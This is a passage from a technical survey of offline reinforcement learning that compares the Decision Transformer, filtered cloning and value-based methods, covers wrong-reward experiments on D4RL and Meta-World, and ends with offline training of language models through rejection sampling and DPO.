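| **Robomimic average** | 0.86 | 0.89 | 0.91 |

These are averages over five training runs. For D4RL, Omori and colleagues report the score at the end of training. For Robomimic, they report the highest success rate from any evaluation during training, which an offline user could not identify without a simulator.

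Filtered cloning's lead is small compared with the variation between training runs, which was about 6 points on D4RL, and it comes almost entirely from the medium-replay data. The results are therefore stronger evidence that the Decision Transformer has no advantage on these tasks than that filtering is better. However, filtered cloning's network had about half as many parameters as the Decision Transformer and trained in about a third of the time.

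Omori and colleagues argue that a success label used as a return-to-go only marks which runs are good, so it does the same job as a filter. A result from Bhargava and colleagues supports this. Training their transformer with the return input, rather than without it, raised its success rate from 78% to 96% at lifting the cube and from 49% to 93% at moving the can. Filtering improved plain cloning by a similar amount, from 0.45 to 0.89.

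Neither method can separate better runs from worse ones when every run gets the same score, as in Robomimic's human demonstrations. Plain cloning did best on those demonstrations. Trained on a skilled operator's runs, it succeeded in 91% of attempts across three tasks, compared with 83% for the Decision Transformer and 46% for CQL.

Chen and colleagues had already tried filtered cloning in 2021. On D4RL medium and medium-replay data, plus a reaching task of their own, cloning the top 10% of the data averaged 56.7 and the Decision Transformer averaged 56.1. They did not consider filtering a realistic method, because finding the best percentage requires testing the policies. On Hopper-medium-replay, cloning scored 70.6 when they kept 10% of the data and 31.0 when they kept 40%. Omori and colleagues avoided tuning the percentage for each dataset by using 10% throughout.

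The Decision Transformer and filtered cloning also performed alike on a task with a real success label. In Key-to-Door, an agent can pick up a key in the first room, then crosses an empty room to a door, where it gets a reward only if it has the key. Chen and colleagues trained on 1,000 random runs, of which about 3% would be expected to succeed. The Decision Transformer then succeeded 71.8% of the time, filtered cloning 69.9% and CQL 13.1%. With 10,000 runs, the first two reached about 95%, while CQL stayed at 13.3%. If the view at the door doesn't show whether the agent has the key, CQL again had to learn from a reward that the state did not determine.

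Filtering can discard too much when data are scarce. On the Atari game Breakout, with a 1% sample of a large public dataset, the Decision Transformer scored 267.5, while cloning scored 138.9 with all of that sample and at most 108.2 with a filter. Brandfonbrener and colleagues explain that such a gap can arise because a return-conditioned policy can learn from poor runs how the game responds to different actions, while filtered cloning discards those runs.

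### When a high score is luck

Imitating high-scoring trajectories can go wrong when the outcome depends on chance. Suppose action A gives a reward of 10 one time in ten and otherwise nothing, while action B always gives 5. A's average reward is 1, so B is much better. In a dataset with 1,000 runs of each action, 100 of the A runs receive a reward of 10.

Every run with a return of 10 used A. A Decision Transformer with a target of 10 therefore learns to choose A, and earns 1 on average. More data would not help, because the same thing would be true of a million runs. Filtering has the same problem if the filter is too strict:

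| Runs that the policy imitates | Probability of choosing A | Average return |
|---|---|---|
| All of them | 50% | 3.0 |
| The top 50% | 10% | 4.6 |
| The top 10% | 50% | 3.0 |
| The top 5% | 100% | 1.0 |
| Only those that returned 5 | 0% | 5.0 |

A value estimate avoids the mistake because it averages all of A's outcomes, including the 900 times A gave no reward. Imitating only the top runs leaves those out.

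With a plain success label the danger is much smaller. Russo (2026), in *Success Conditioning as Policy Improvement*, proves that a policy that exactly imitates the successful runs cannot have a lower success rate than the behaviour policy. At each state, the relative improvement is at least

$$\left(\frac{\text{standard deviation of the actions' success rates}}{\text{average success rate}}\right)^2$$

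where both quantities weight the actions by how often the behaviour policy takes them. For the two grips, the average is 0.4 and the standard deviation is 0.2, so the formula gives 25%, which matches the rise from 40% to 50%.

The improvement can also be tiny. If two equally common actions succeed 49.5% and 50.5% of the time, imitating successes raises the success rate from 50% to 50.005%. Always choosing the better action would give 50.5%, and with enough data that action would be easy to identify.

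Turning each return into a random success label, with a probability proportional to the return, extends Russo's guarantee to other scores. In the example, a return of 10 always counts as a success, 5 counts half the time and 0 never does. This gives about 100 successes for A and 500 for B. A policy that imitates these successes earns 4.3 on average, compared with 3.0 in the data. A fixed threshold can do better or much worse, as the table shows. The guarantee also assumes that the policy learns the frequencies exactly and that the state includes everything the behaviour policy's choices depended on.

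*You Can't Count on Luck* (Paster, McIlraith and Ba, 2022) proposes a different remedy called ESPER. It groups the runs, then conditions the policy on each group's average return instead of each run's own return. In the example, one group would hold all the runs of A, with an average of 1, and the other all the runs of B, with an average of 5. To keep luck out of the grouping, ESPER trains a second network to predict the next state and adjusts the groups so that knowing a run's group doesn't help with this prediction.

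Paster and colleagues built three tasks that involve chance: a gambling game, Connect Four against a partly random opponent, and the puzzle game 2048. The highest possible average score on each is 1.

| Task | Decision Transformer | CQL | ESPER |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gambling | −0.02 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| Connect Four | 0.80 | 0.61 | 0.99 |
| 2048 | 0.57 | 0.70 | 0.81 |

CQL handled the gambling game perfectly but did worse than the Decision Transformer at Connect Four, so averaging over luck does not guarantee a good policy. *Dichotomy of Control* (2022) objects that groups formed this way may still contain information about chance events that a policy cannot reproduce.

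Most standard benchmarks don't reveal the problem because they involve little or no randomness. Bhargava and colleagues added random noise to the policies' actions during evaluation. With heavy noise and medium-replay data, CQL was more robust than the Decision Transformer. But the training data contained no such noise, so the test doesn't show what happens when a policy learns from lucky runs.

### Why imitation rarely combines runs

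Without chance, return conditioning can find the best policy, but only if the data contain runs that achieve the best return. Brandfonbrener and colleagues prove that, with unlimited data and a suitable target, the loss compared with the best policy is at most

$$\epsilon\left(\frac{1}{\alpha}+3\right)H^2$$

Here $\epsilon$ is the largest probability that a step has an unusual outcome, and $\alpha$ is the smallest share of runs from any starting state that reach the target return. If $\epsilon=0$, the loss is zero for any positive $\alpha$. But if $\alpha$ is small, a limited dataset may contain no runs that reach the target. In the 20-step lock described earlier, only about one random run in a million succeeds.

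In the earlier two-step example, filtered cloning copies the best recorded run, BA, and earns 2. It can't find AA, which earns 3 if returns are sums of per-step rewards, because AA isn't in any recorded run. But if AA jams the machine and scores 0, filtered cloning still earns 2, because it copies a run that achieved that score.

*Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) describes poor stitching as the Decision Transformer's central limitation. An example from Brandfonbrener and colleagues shows that it can occur even with unlimited data. Adapted to the robot arm, their example has two sets of runs. In one, the arm starts far from the cup, moves to it half the time, and fumbles the grip whenever it does. In the other, the arm starts beside the cup and always lifts it.

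The Bellman equation links these runs at the cup, so moving there gets a value of 1. A return-conditioned policy doesn't link them. Every run from the far start has a return of 0, so the policy has no examples of reaching a target of 1 from there, and imitating the runs with a return of 0 leads the arm to fumble. Giving the policy the history can make this worse, because every recorded run that began far away and reached the cup ended in a fumble.

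Brandfonbrener and colleagues tested this with a simulated point that moves around a wall to a goal. Some runs went from the start into an area from which other runs reached the goal. A return-conditioned policy without memory did almost as well as value-based methods, while the Decision Transformer failed completely. When they added runs that left the start in another direction, the policy without memory failed too. It had succeeded earlier by copying the most common action at the start, with little contribution from the target return. TD3+BC, one of the value-based methods, also struggled with the added runs.

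Another test used the same random walks and changed only the reward. When the reward rose gradually towards the goal, return-conditioned policies worked well, though not as well as IQL. They did worse when only reaching the goal earned a reward. They failed when a ring of negative reward surrounded the goal. The data still contained the right movements, but hardly any runs had a good score, because a random walk that reached the goal usually spent longer in the ring and ended with a negative total.

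### Adding value estimates

One remedy is to correct the scores before training. Yamagata, Khalil and Santos-Rodríguez (2022), in *Q-learning Decision Transformer*, first learn a value function $\hat V$ with CQL. They then work backwards through each run and replace its return-to-go wherever the estimated value is higher:

$$R_{t-1}\leftarrow r_{t-1}+\max\left(R_t,\hat V(s_t)\right)$$

Suppose CQL gives the position beside the cup a value of 0.9. A run that moved to the cup and then fumbled now has a return-to-go of 0.9 at its start, far from the cup, so a policy given that target learns to make the same approach. CQL's estimates are deliberately low, so the replacement returns are less likely to exceed what is possible.

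Yamagata and colleagues compared the methods on a small grid with random runs, after removing the near-perfect ones. The Decision Transformer scored 15.9, CQL 40.0 and the combined method 42.2. The combined method also kept working on delayed-reward tasks where CQL failed. This makes sense because if CQL's values are too low, the maximum keeps the recorded returns and the method becomes an ordinary Decision Transformer. But the maximum also keeps lucky returns, so in the example with A and B, A's wins would still count as 10.

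*How to Provably Improve Return Conditioned Supervised Learning?* (Liu, Yang and colleagues, 2025) changes the target instead. At each state, the policy aims for the highest return-to-go that any recorded run achieved from there. Once the arm is beside the cup, the target rises from 0 to 1 and the arm lifts the cup. But at the far start, the highest recorded return is still 0, so the arm moves to the cup only half the time. A version that looks several steps ahead can remove this limit.

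Liu and colleagues prove that their policy is at least as good as one with a conventional target. The guarantee is mainly useful when outcomes depend little on chance, because the highest recorded return may be due to luck. In the example of A and B, this target would be 10, and the policy would choose A.

A value estimate can also be added directly to the training loss. *Q-value Regularized Transformer for Offline Reinforcement Learning* (2024) describes a Decision Transformer trained both to imitate recorded actions and to favor actions with high estimated values, much as DTR does with learned rewards. The values come from multi-step TD learning, so they can still be less accurate when rewards arrive late.

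*QHyer* (Lei, Wang and colleagues, 2026) avoids TD learning. Its policy conditions on an estimate of how likely each state and action is to lead to the goal, instead of the return-to-go. A network learns this estimate from relabelled goals, using what happened later in each run, as Monte Carlo methods do. A second estimate gives more weight to the better recorded outcomes, so that the policy aims for better outcomes than the behaviour policy's average.

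With a success label, the return-to-go is zero throughout every failed run, so it doesn't distinguish a run that made good progress before a mistake from one that made none. On one AntMaze dataset, Lei and colleagues found that the return-to-go gave a distinguishing signal for 25% of the recorded states and actions, while their estimate did so for 92%. Their measure counts only whether the signal varies, so the higher percentage doesn't show that their estimate is accurate.

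## When offline learning succeeds with a wrong or empty reward

On several popular datasets, a policy can score well after training on rewards that are all zero, or on the true rewards with their signs reversed. On these datasets, a method that learns from final scores or comparisons can therefore match one that learns from per-step rewards without learning much from its feedback.

### Zeros and constants in place of the reward

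Shin and colleagues found this problem while choosing datasets for OPRL, their preference-based method. They replaced every reward in a D4RL dataset with zero, or with the dataset's average reward, and trained policies with AWR, the weighted form of imitation described earlier. The table shows average returns over three training runs. The *random* data come from a policy that acts at random, and the *expert* data from a fully trained one.

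| Dataset | True rewards | Constant | Zeros | Acting at random | Degradation |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hopper-medium | 1,152 | 1,193 | 964 | 18 | 0% |
| Hopper-random | 123 | 130 | 29 | 18 | 0% |
| HalfCheetah-medium | 4,096 | 3,984 | 3,898 | −286 | 2.5% |
| HalfCheetah-expert | 468 | 511 | 493 | −286 | 0% |
| Maze2D-umaze | 104 | 57 | 55 | 50 | 87.3% |
| Maze2D-medium | 135 | 31 | 35 | 45 | 86.3% |

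The last column measures how much performance depends on the true rewards:

$$\text{degradation}=\frac{\max\left(J_{\text{true}}-J_{\text{best}},\,0\right)}{J_{\text{true}}-J_{\text{worst}}}$$

Here $J_{\text{best}}$ and $J_{\text{worst}}$ are the highest and lowest of the three returns obtained without the true rewards. For Maze2D-umaze, the loss is $104.4-56.5=47.9$ out of a possible $104.4-49.5=54.9$, or 87%. Shin and colleagues used 20% as the threshold for a suitable test of reward learning. This threshold is somewhat arbitrary. *Offline Preference-Based Apprenticeship Learning* (Shin, Brown and Dragan, 2021), an earlier version of the same work, set it at 25%, which would exclude HalfCheetah-random, whose loss is 20.0%.

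When every reward is zero, AWR weights all actions equally and so becomes plain behaviour cloning. A positive constant reward makes it favour longer runs, and in Hopper a run ends when the robot falls. That is probably why the constant raised the return on Hopper-random from 29 to 130, slightly more than the true rewards did. HalfCheetah runs all last 1,000 steps, and a constant reward made little difference on the medium dataset. In the maze data, the ball rolls between random points, so only the reward identifies the target.

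Low degradation can also mean that the algorithm makes poor use of rewards. With the true rewards, AWR earned a return of 468 when trained on HalfCheetah's expert data and 4,096 when trained on its medium data. All three policies trained on the expert data were therefore bad, so their similar returns don't show that the reward was unnecessary.

### Five algorithms and three wrong rewards

*Survival Instinct in Offline Reinforcement Learning* (Li, Misra and colleagues, 2023) reports a much larger experiment, with about 16,000 trained policies. The experiment tested CQL, IQL, the Decision Transformer and two algorithms with proven pessimism, ATAC and PSPI. Like OPAC, ATAC and PSPI judge a policy by a value function that rates it about as low as the data allow.

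Each algorithm trained on the true rewards and on three wrong versions: all zeros, random numbers between 0 and 1, and the true rewards multiplied by −1. These are ATAC's D4RL scores, averaged over ten training runs:

| Dataset | Plain cloning | True | Zero | Random | Negated |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hopper-random | 3.6 | 5.6 | 22.6 | 18.4 | 30.5 |
| Hopper-medium | 53.3 | 84.8 | 94.0 | 92.3 | 91.5 |
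| Hopper-medium-replay | 26.7 | 101.5 | 65.7 | 77.2 | 48.1 |
| Walker2d-medium | 68.1 | 86.8 | 76.6 | 76.8 | 72.7 |
| Walker2d-medium-replay | 19.3 | 85.7 | 67.2 | 66.5 | 42.3 |
| HalfCheetah-medium | 42.2 | 51.2 | 43.1 | 43.0 | 41.4 |
| HalfCheetah-medium-expert | 67.9 | 91.5 | 46.4 | 44.9 | 41.0 |
| HalfCheetah-expert | 92.9 | 94.0 | 92.4 | 92.4 | 93.1 |

On Hopper-medium, all three wrong rewards gave better policies than the true one. The recorded runs lasted 457 steps on average. The policy trained on zeros stayed upright for almost all of the 1,000 steps allowed, compared with 808 steps for the policy trained on true rewards. In these data a run's score is nearly proportional to its length, so a policy that hops as in the recorded runs but never falls scores well.

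A policy can learn to stay upright without learning to do the task. On Hopper-random, the policy trained on negated rewards lasted 959 steps and scored 30.5. Hopper's reward includes one point for each step the robot stays upright, and that bonus alone accounts for a score of about 30, so the robot hardly moved forward.

Wrong rewards also did little harm on expert data, at least with ATAC, PSPI and the Decision Transformer. They did more harm on the medium-replay data, which mix many stages of training, but the policies still beat cloning. On HalfCheetah, where no run ends early, policies trained with wrong rewards usually did about as well as cloning or worse. The main exceptions were on the medium-expert data, where cloning scored 67.9, CQL scored 81.2 with zero rewards, and the Decision Transformer scored between 78 and 81 with each of the three wrong rewards.

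The same pattern appeared on 15 manipulation tasks from Meta-World, with some exceptions. For each task, Li and colleagues recorded 10 runs of a scripted policy and 100 runs of the same script with random noise added to its actions. They then trained policies on this data and tested them on new goals. On the peg insertion task, cloning succeeded 58% of the time. ATAC succeeded 82% of the time with true rewards, 88% with zeros and 92% with negated rewards. The pattern did not hold, for example, on the task of inserting an object by hand into a hole, where ATAC's success rate fell from 80% with true rewards to 36% with zeros.

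### Why staying within the data can be enough

Li and colleagues explain these results through *survival instinct* and *positive data bias*. Survival instinct is the tendency of pessimistic algorithms to favour policies that can stay within the recorded states and actions for a whole run. Positive data bias means that such policies are also good at the task.

They illustrate this with a grid world that contains a key, worth +1, and lava, worth −1. Recording stopped when the agent touched the lava. Other runs continued until time ran out, and an agent that reached the key could stay there forever. The runs were far from optimal and did not cover the whole grid.

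They trained a policy with pessimistic value iteration, which, as *PAC Guarantees for Reinforcement Learning* (2026) describes it, subtracts a penalty for uncertainty from each value estimate, much as PARTED does. In the grid world, the penalty is proportional to $1/\sqrt{n(s,a)}$, where $n(s,a)$ is the number of times the action appears in that state. The result follows in four steps:

1. The records contain nothing after a step into the lava, so whatever follows gets the lowest possible value.
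2. The Bellman equation carries that low value back to the moves that led to the lava.
3. Paths that stay in well-recorded squares to the end avoid the penalty. Many of them lead to the key, because an agent can stay there indefinitely.
4. The wrong reward can influence only the choice among these paths, and most of them are good.

All three wrong rewards produced the same successful policy. Plain cloning failed because it copies recorded moves one at a time, including those that lead towards lava a few steps later.

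Pessimism has to be strong for this to work. Suppose every recorded step has a reward of −1 and the discount factor is 0.99, so staying within the data forever has a value of −100. If the algorithm assigned a value of zero to anything outside the data, the best plan would be to leave the data immediately. Li and colleagues allowed ATAC's value estimates to go as low as −200 for rewards no lower than −1, so leaving could look worse than staying.

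The opposite happens in online learning, where a learner with negated rewards would learn to fail quickly. *Offline Reinforcement Learning in Large State Spaces* (2025) describes optimism as a reason to leave the current data and pessimism as a reason to stay within it.

### The theorem and its condition

Li and colleagues prove a general version. Let $J(\pi)$ be the true expected return of a policy and $\pi^*$ the best policy. Consider all policies that almost never leave the data and, among those, earn nearly the highest possible *wrong* reward. The data are $1/\epsilon$-positively biased if every such policy satisfies

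$$J(\pi^*)-J(\pi)\le\epsilon$$

apart from a small allowance for "almost" and "nearly". The theorem says that a sufficiently pessimistic algorithm, trained on the wrong reward, then finds a policy within about $\epsilon$ of the best one, and that this policy rarely leaves the data. The data must also include every state and action that the best policy visits.

The theorem assumes that staying within the data is good enough, which is already much of its conclusion. It adds that a pessimistic algorithm will find a policy that stays within the data without an explicit instruction to do so. Li and colleagues prove this for ATAC, PSPI and several other methods, but not for IQL, CQL or the Decision Transformer.

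Three situations satisfy the condition:

- **The wrong reward ranks policies correctly.** Adding $\gamma\varphi(s')-\varphi(s)$ to every reward, for example, changes the numbers but not the ranking. Here $\varphi$ is any function of the state.
- **The best policy produced all the data.** Staying within the data then means copying it.
- **Longer runs are better.** This happens when people stop a run as soon as it goes badly, or never take an action from which even the best policy could not recover.

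The second case is more fragile than it looks because an action counts as within the data even if it appears only once. If an expert makes a terrible move once in a thousand steps, a wrong reward could favour that move, whereas cloning would copy it only that often.

To estimate the bias of a real dataset, Li and colleagues propose training with each wrong reward and measuring the true returns:

$$\text{estimated bias}=\frac{\hat J^*}{\max\left(\hat J^*-\min(J_{\text{zero}},J_{\text{random}},J_{\text{negated}}),\,0\right)}$$

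where $\hat J^*$ is an estimate of the best possible return. If that is an expert's score of 100, ATAC's results give about 12 for Hopper-medium and 1.7 for HalfCheetah-medium. The estimate is infinite when even the worst of the three policies reaches $\hat J^*$.

This measure shows how well a policy can do without the right reward, but not how much the right reward would add. For example, HalfCheetah-medium has a low bias, yet ATAC scored only 8 points higher there with true rewards than with zero rewards. Shin and colleagues' measure includes the result with true rewards, so it is more useful for choosing a benchmark. Both measures require a simulator and depend on the algorithm.

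### Information that remains without the reward

Some information about the task remains after the rewards are replaced with zeros. For Hopper and Walker2d, Li and colleagues also deleted the last step of every run that ended in a fall, which indirectly gives the algorithm the information that falling is bad. If those steps had stayed in the data, falling would have counted as a legitimate way to end a run, and negated rewards would have made it attractive.

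The deletion also complicates the comparison between algorithms. On Walker2d-medium, CQL's score fell from 81.4 with true rewards to 2.0 with zeros, but the collapse didn't require a wrong reward. CQL scored only 2.1 with true rewards after the falls were deleted, while ATAC's score hardly changed in that test, from 86.8 to 86.4. Li and colleagues suspect that CQL's value estimates become unstable without recorded endings.

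In their Meta-World experiments, Li and colleagues ended each successful run at the goal and marked it as finished, while failed runs timed out after 500 steps. The algorithms treat a finished run as one that could continue forever, so the mark works as a success label. They say that the original version of Meta-World, in which all runs last 500 steps, does not generally have this bias.

The researchers also used the true reward to choose settings. For every dataset and every wrong reward, they tried up to four levels of pessimism with each algorithm except the Decision Transformer, and kept the level whose policies scored best on the true reward in a few trial runs. Someone with only a fixed dataset and no reward could not choose the level this way.

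These details limit the claim that offline learning can do without rewards, but they also suggest a way to use the effect. If people can recognise unsafe steps, they can delete them and rely on pessimism to keep the policy close to the remaining data. Li and colleagues tried this on 16 simulated safety datasets, in which a robot must complete a task without exceeding a cost limit. After they removed every step with a cost, ATAC stayed within the limit on nine datasets, compared with seven for the best specialised method on each dataset. On two tasks in which a car drives in circles, ATAC's costs were between five and six times the limit. Li and colleagues call the results preliminary. They used three training runs per dataset and chose the settings using the test results.

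### What this means for earlier results

A policy's score on a dataset such as Hopper-medium depends on the data, the algorithm's pessimism and the feedback. Training the same algorithm with every reward set to zero shows how much of the score the data and pessimism can produce on their own. Training it with negated rewards tests whether the direction of the feedback mattered.

Results for the Decision Transformer show why this control matters. It lost about one point on D4RL when Bhargava and colleagues moved all rewards to the end of each run. Li and colleagues' version lost little more on the same nine kinds of data when the rewards were wrong, averaging 70.9 with true rewards, 68.1 with zeros and 69.0 with negated rewards. Most of the loss came from the medium-replay data. The reward made almost no difference on the medium and medium-expert data, so good results there cannot show that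 the model handles late rewards well.

The same caution applies to some results on learning from comparisons. DTR scored 90.7 on Hopper-medium after training on human comparisons, but ATAC scored 94.0 on the same dataset with every reward set to zero. Because the two algorithms differ, this doesn't prove that the comparisons were useless. Only a zero-reward run of DTR could show how much they contributed.

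OPRL's learned reward did better than an uninformative one in the mazes. In the small maze it scored 93.5, on a scale where true rewards give 100, while all-zero rewards would score about 10. On Hopper-medium it scored 93.6, but a constant positive reward would have scored 104, so the answers to the comparisons gave no advantage there.

Some recent work includes a zero-reward control. *Subspace Inference Enables Efficient Active Reward Learning from Preferences* (2026) reports scores for IQL with true rewards and with all-zero rewards on every offline task. On most tasks, learned rewards scored between the two. Researchers also still test reward labels on D4RL. *Minimal Ingredients for Reward Assignment from Expert Demonstrations* (2025) removes the rewards from 23 D4RL datasets, including the running and hopping tasks, and assigns new ones using a single good run. On datasets like Hopper-medium,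 a high score after such relabelling is weak evidence for the new labels unless all-zero rewards score clearly lower.

Language models that learn within a prompt can also improve without correct rewards. In this setup, a model sees its earlier attempts with their scores, and its later attempts improve. *Imitation Dominates Reinforcement* (2026) found that the improvement was almost the same on three benchmarks when the scores were random or missing. Even when high and low scores were swapped, the model did much better than with independent attempts. Here too, improvement alone doesn't show that the rewards caused it, although pessimism is not the explanation because the model isn't trained on a fixed dataset.

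### Datasets where the reward matters

A benchmark for reward learning should therefore use datasets on which training with wrong rewards fails. Choi, Jung and colleagues (2024), in *Listwise Reward Estimation for Offline Preference-based Reinforcement Learning*, built one from Meta-World. For each of eight tasks, they trained a policy online until it succeeded in roughly half of its attempts, and saved everything it did during training. They then trained IQL on this data with the true rewards and with the same three wrong ones.

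Averaged over the eight tasks, IQL succeeded in 86% of attempts when trained with true rewards, 10% with zero rewards, 9% with random rewards and 0.3% with negated rewards. On the object-sweeping task, the success rate fell from 98.3% with true rewards to 0.2% with zero rewards.

Two of these tasks also appear in Li and colleagues' experiment, with the same algorithm but different data:

| Task | Data | IQL, true rewards | IQL, zeros |
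|---|---|---|---|
| Putting a lid on a box | Noisy scripted runs (Li and colleagues) | 58% | 54% |
| Putting a lid on a box | Learning history (Choi and colleagues) | 93% | 0.5% |
| Opening a drawer | Noisy scripted runs (Li and colleagues) | 93% | 84% |
| Opening a drawer | Learning history (Choi and colleagues) | 100% | 26% |

Whether the reward matters therefore depends on the data, not only on the task. In the scripted data, even the noisy runs are attempts at the right behavior, so imitating them works fairly well. A learning history contains many kinds of failure, and only the reward distinguishes them from success.

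On this benchmark, the standard two-stage preference-based method succeeded in 40% of attempts with 500 comparisons, while Choi and colleagues' method, LiRE, succeeded in 75%. LiRE places each new clip in a ranked list by comparing it with clips already there, which yields many more ordered pairs from the same number of answers. It also changes the formula that turns rewards into predicted choices.

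Average success was 10% with zero rewards and 86% with true rewards. The standard procedure achieved about 40% of that gain, and LiRE about 85%. On three of the eight tasks, the standard procedure did no better than zeros, and on two of those it did slightly worse. This was partly because of too little training. When Choi and colleagues trained the reward network for 5,000 passes over the comparisons instead of 300, the procedure's average rose to 57%. The comparisons came from the true rewards, so the benchmark tests how well a method uses reliable answers, not how well it copes with human inconsistency.

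### Diverse data make errors in the reward more costly

The theory of trajectory-level feedback favours data with wide coverage, but the wrong-reward experiments show that ATAC can do worse on such data when the rewards are wrong. With true rewards, ATAC scored 101.5 on the varied medium-replay data for Hopper and 84.8 on the narrower medium data. With all rewards set to zero, it scored 65.7 on medium-replay and 94.0 on medium.

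When the data are more varied, a policy can stay within them in more ways, some of them bad. Learning then depends more on the reward to separate good behavior from bad, so errors in the reward do more damage. A team with accurate labels should therefore collect varied runs. If labels are few or unreliable, a smaller set of runs from competent operators who stop when things go wrong may work better.

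### When the data favour the wrong behaviour

The same tendency can work against the user's aim. Suppose a hospital's records end when a patient goes home, so patients who recover quickly have short records and the sickest have long ones. If the data don't mark going home as the end of an episode, a pessimistic algorithm treats what follows as unknown and assigns it a low value. Even a correct reward may not offset this. If recovery earns 1 but the algorithm values the unknown at −10, going home is worth −9 and staying in hospital without recovering is worth 0, so the algorithm keeps the patient in hospital.

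Marking the discharge as a successful ending would solve this problem, as the goal markers did in Meta-World. Other biases are harder to remove. If doctors rarely offered a treatment to one group of patients, a pessimistic policy will tend to withhold it from them too, even if it would have worked well. Li and colleagues warn that social biases in the data can persist this way, and that changing the reward does not easily correct them.

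## Training language models offline from final outcomes

Many records of language models' work have only a final label. For example, a program marks a mathematics solution right or wrong, a test checks whether an agent completed its task, or a person picks the better of two answers. The methods used for robots also apply here, but much of the theory is weaker because a language model's state is very different from a robot's.

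### Text as a trajectory

A language model writes one *token* (a word or part of a word) at a time. The state is the prompt plus everything written so far, and the action is the next token. If the model uses software tools, the state also includes their replies. The reward is zero until the end.

Most methods also hold the model close to a reference model $\pi_{\text{ref}}$, usually the same model before this stage of training. Wang, Hao and colleagues (2024), in *Offline Reinforcement Learning for LLM Multi-Step Reasoning*, write the aim as maximising

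$$\mathbb{E}\left[R-\beta\sum_t\log\frac{\pi(a_t\mid s_t)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(a_t\mid s_t)}\right]$$

where $R$ is the final reward and $\beta$ sets how much it costs to move away from the reference model.

The usual online method is GRPO, in which the model writes a group of new answers to each problem during training and learns to favour those that score above the group's average.

### Coverage when no state repeats

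Once two texts diverge, they never reach the same state again, so for a language model, state-action coverage becomes trajectory coverage. If the target policy makes each token of a 500-token solution 5% more likely than the behaviour policy does, it makes the whole solution about 40 billion times as likely.

Real differences can be far larger. *What Does Multi-Turn Reinforcement Learning Really Improve in LLM Agents?* (2026) compares an agent trained online with the base model it started from. The base model assigned the trained agent's individual actions about the same probability as its own. Over a whole successful run, however, the ratio between the two models' probabilities reached roughly $10^{99}$ (a natural logarithm of about 228). A dataset recorded from the base model would almost certainly contain no such run.

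Coverage is much better for a more modest target. Suppose a model solves a problem in 25% of its attempts, and the target policy produces only the model's correct solutions, in the same relative proportions. Each correct solution is then four times as likely under the target policy as under the original model, so the trajectory concentrability coefficient is 4, however long the solutions are. A model that learned this policy exactly would always solve the problem.

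Imitating successful attempts helps only with problems that the model already solves sometimes. If the model succeeds once in a thousand attempts, the coverage coefficient is 1,000, and if it never succeeds, there is nothing to imitate. Coverage of the training problems also doesn't guarantee correct answers to the new problems that users bring. Those depend on the network responding similarly to similar texts, which the theory does not describe.

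### Learning from right and wrong answers

The simplest method is filtered behaviour cloning, which language-model researchers usually call rejection sampling. The model generates answers and then trains only on those that a checker marked correct. *Learning to Learn from Language Feedback with Social Meta-Learning* (2026) classes this as a form of offline reinforcement learning. The method favours easy problems, because a problem that the model solves in nine of ten attempts supplies nine training examples, while a problem it solves in one of ten supplies only one.

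Lu, Fan and colleagues (2026), in *PCL-Reasoner-V1.5*, also learn from the wrong answers. Let $\bar p(y\mid x)$ be the geometric mean of the probabilities that the model gives to the tokens of answer $y$ to problem $x$. With $R=1$ for a right answer and $R=-1$ for a wrong one, training minimises

$$L=-\sum_i R_i\,\bar p(y_i\mid x_i)$$

This raises the probability of right answers and lowers that of wrong ones. Because $\bar p$ can't fall below zero, the gain from suppressing any one wrong answer is limited. If the loss used the logarithm of the probability instead, it could fall without limit as a wrong answer became less likely.

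Lu and colleagues started with a 32-billion-parameter model already trained on 666,000 solutions written by a stronger model. They used the 32-billion-parameter model to generate eight answers to each of 6,068 hard problems. They then removed problems whose answers were all right or all wrong, as well as very long right answers, which left 14,512 right and 15,703 wrong answers.

Training on these raised accuracy from 85.7% to 90.9% on the 2024 AIME, a mathematics competition, and from 84.2% to 85.6% on the 2025 one. Each test has 30 problems, so the gains are about one and a half problems in 2024 and less than half a problem in 2025. The answers also became 36% longer on the 2024 test and 53% longer on the 2025 test. Lu and colleagues present offline training as more stable and efficient than GRPO, but they did not train the same model with GRPO. They also did not try training on the right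 answers alone, so it is unclear how much the wrong ones contributed.

### Direct preference optimization

Direct preference optimization (DPO), which Rafailov and colleagues introduced in 2023, learns from pairs of answers without fitting a separate reward model. Wang and colleagues derive it from a version of the Bellman equation. For the objective above, the best policy $\pi^*$ and its value function $V^*$ satisfy, at every token,

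$$V^*(s_t)-V^*(s_{t+1})=r(s_t,a_t)-\beta\log\frac{\pi^*(a_t\mid s_t)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(a_t\mid s_t)}$$

When these equations are added up over a whole answer $y$ to prompt $x$, all the values in the middle cancel:

$$R(y)=V^*(x)+\beta\log\frac{\pi^*(y\mid x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y\mid x)}$$

Two answers to the same prompt share the term $V^*(x)$, so it disappears from the difference between their rewards. Putting that difference into the Bradley-Terry model gives the DPO loss for a preferred answer $y^+$ and a rejected answer $y^-$:

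$$L_{\text{DPO}}=-\log\sigma\!\left(\beta\log\frac{\pi(y^+\mid x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y^+\mid x)}-\beta\log\frac{\pi(y^-\mid x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y^-\mid x)}\right),\qquad \sigma(z)=\frac{1}{1+e^{-z}}$$

With $\beta=0.1$, a common setting, the model predicts the preference with 90% confidence once the ratio of the two answers' probabilities has grown by a factor of about 3.5 billion. Spread evenly over two 200-token answers, this is a change of less than 6% in each token's probability.

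The DPO loss contains only a total for each answer, with no separate credit for single steps. It therefore pushes down the probability of every token in the rejected answer with equal weight, except that if both answers open with the same words, those words cancel out. If a rejected solution contains nine sound steps, worded differently from the preferred answer, and one error, DPO pushes down all ten.

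DPO also needs pairs of answers, one preferred and one rejected. When a checker can mark each answer separately, researchers have to build these pairs by matching right and wrong answers to the same problem. They can't build any from a problem that the model always or never solves.

### When preferred answers become less likely

Like CPL's loss, the DPO loss does not stop probability from moving to answers that nobody compared. The loss can fall while the preferred answer becomes less likely, for example if the probabilities of the preferred and rejected answers drop from 0.4 each to 0.1 and 0.001.

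Razin, Malladi and colleagues (2024), in *Unintentional Unalignment*, call this likelihood displacement and produced it with a single prompt and one-word answers. They trained OLMo-1B, a small language model, to prefer "No" to "Never" as a reply to a statement. The probability of "No" fell from 0.85 to 0.01 at its lowest, while "Yes" became much more likely. In a larger test, they trained Llama-3-8B-Instruct to prefer refusals when given unsafe requests, and its refusal rate fell from 74.4% to 33.4%.

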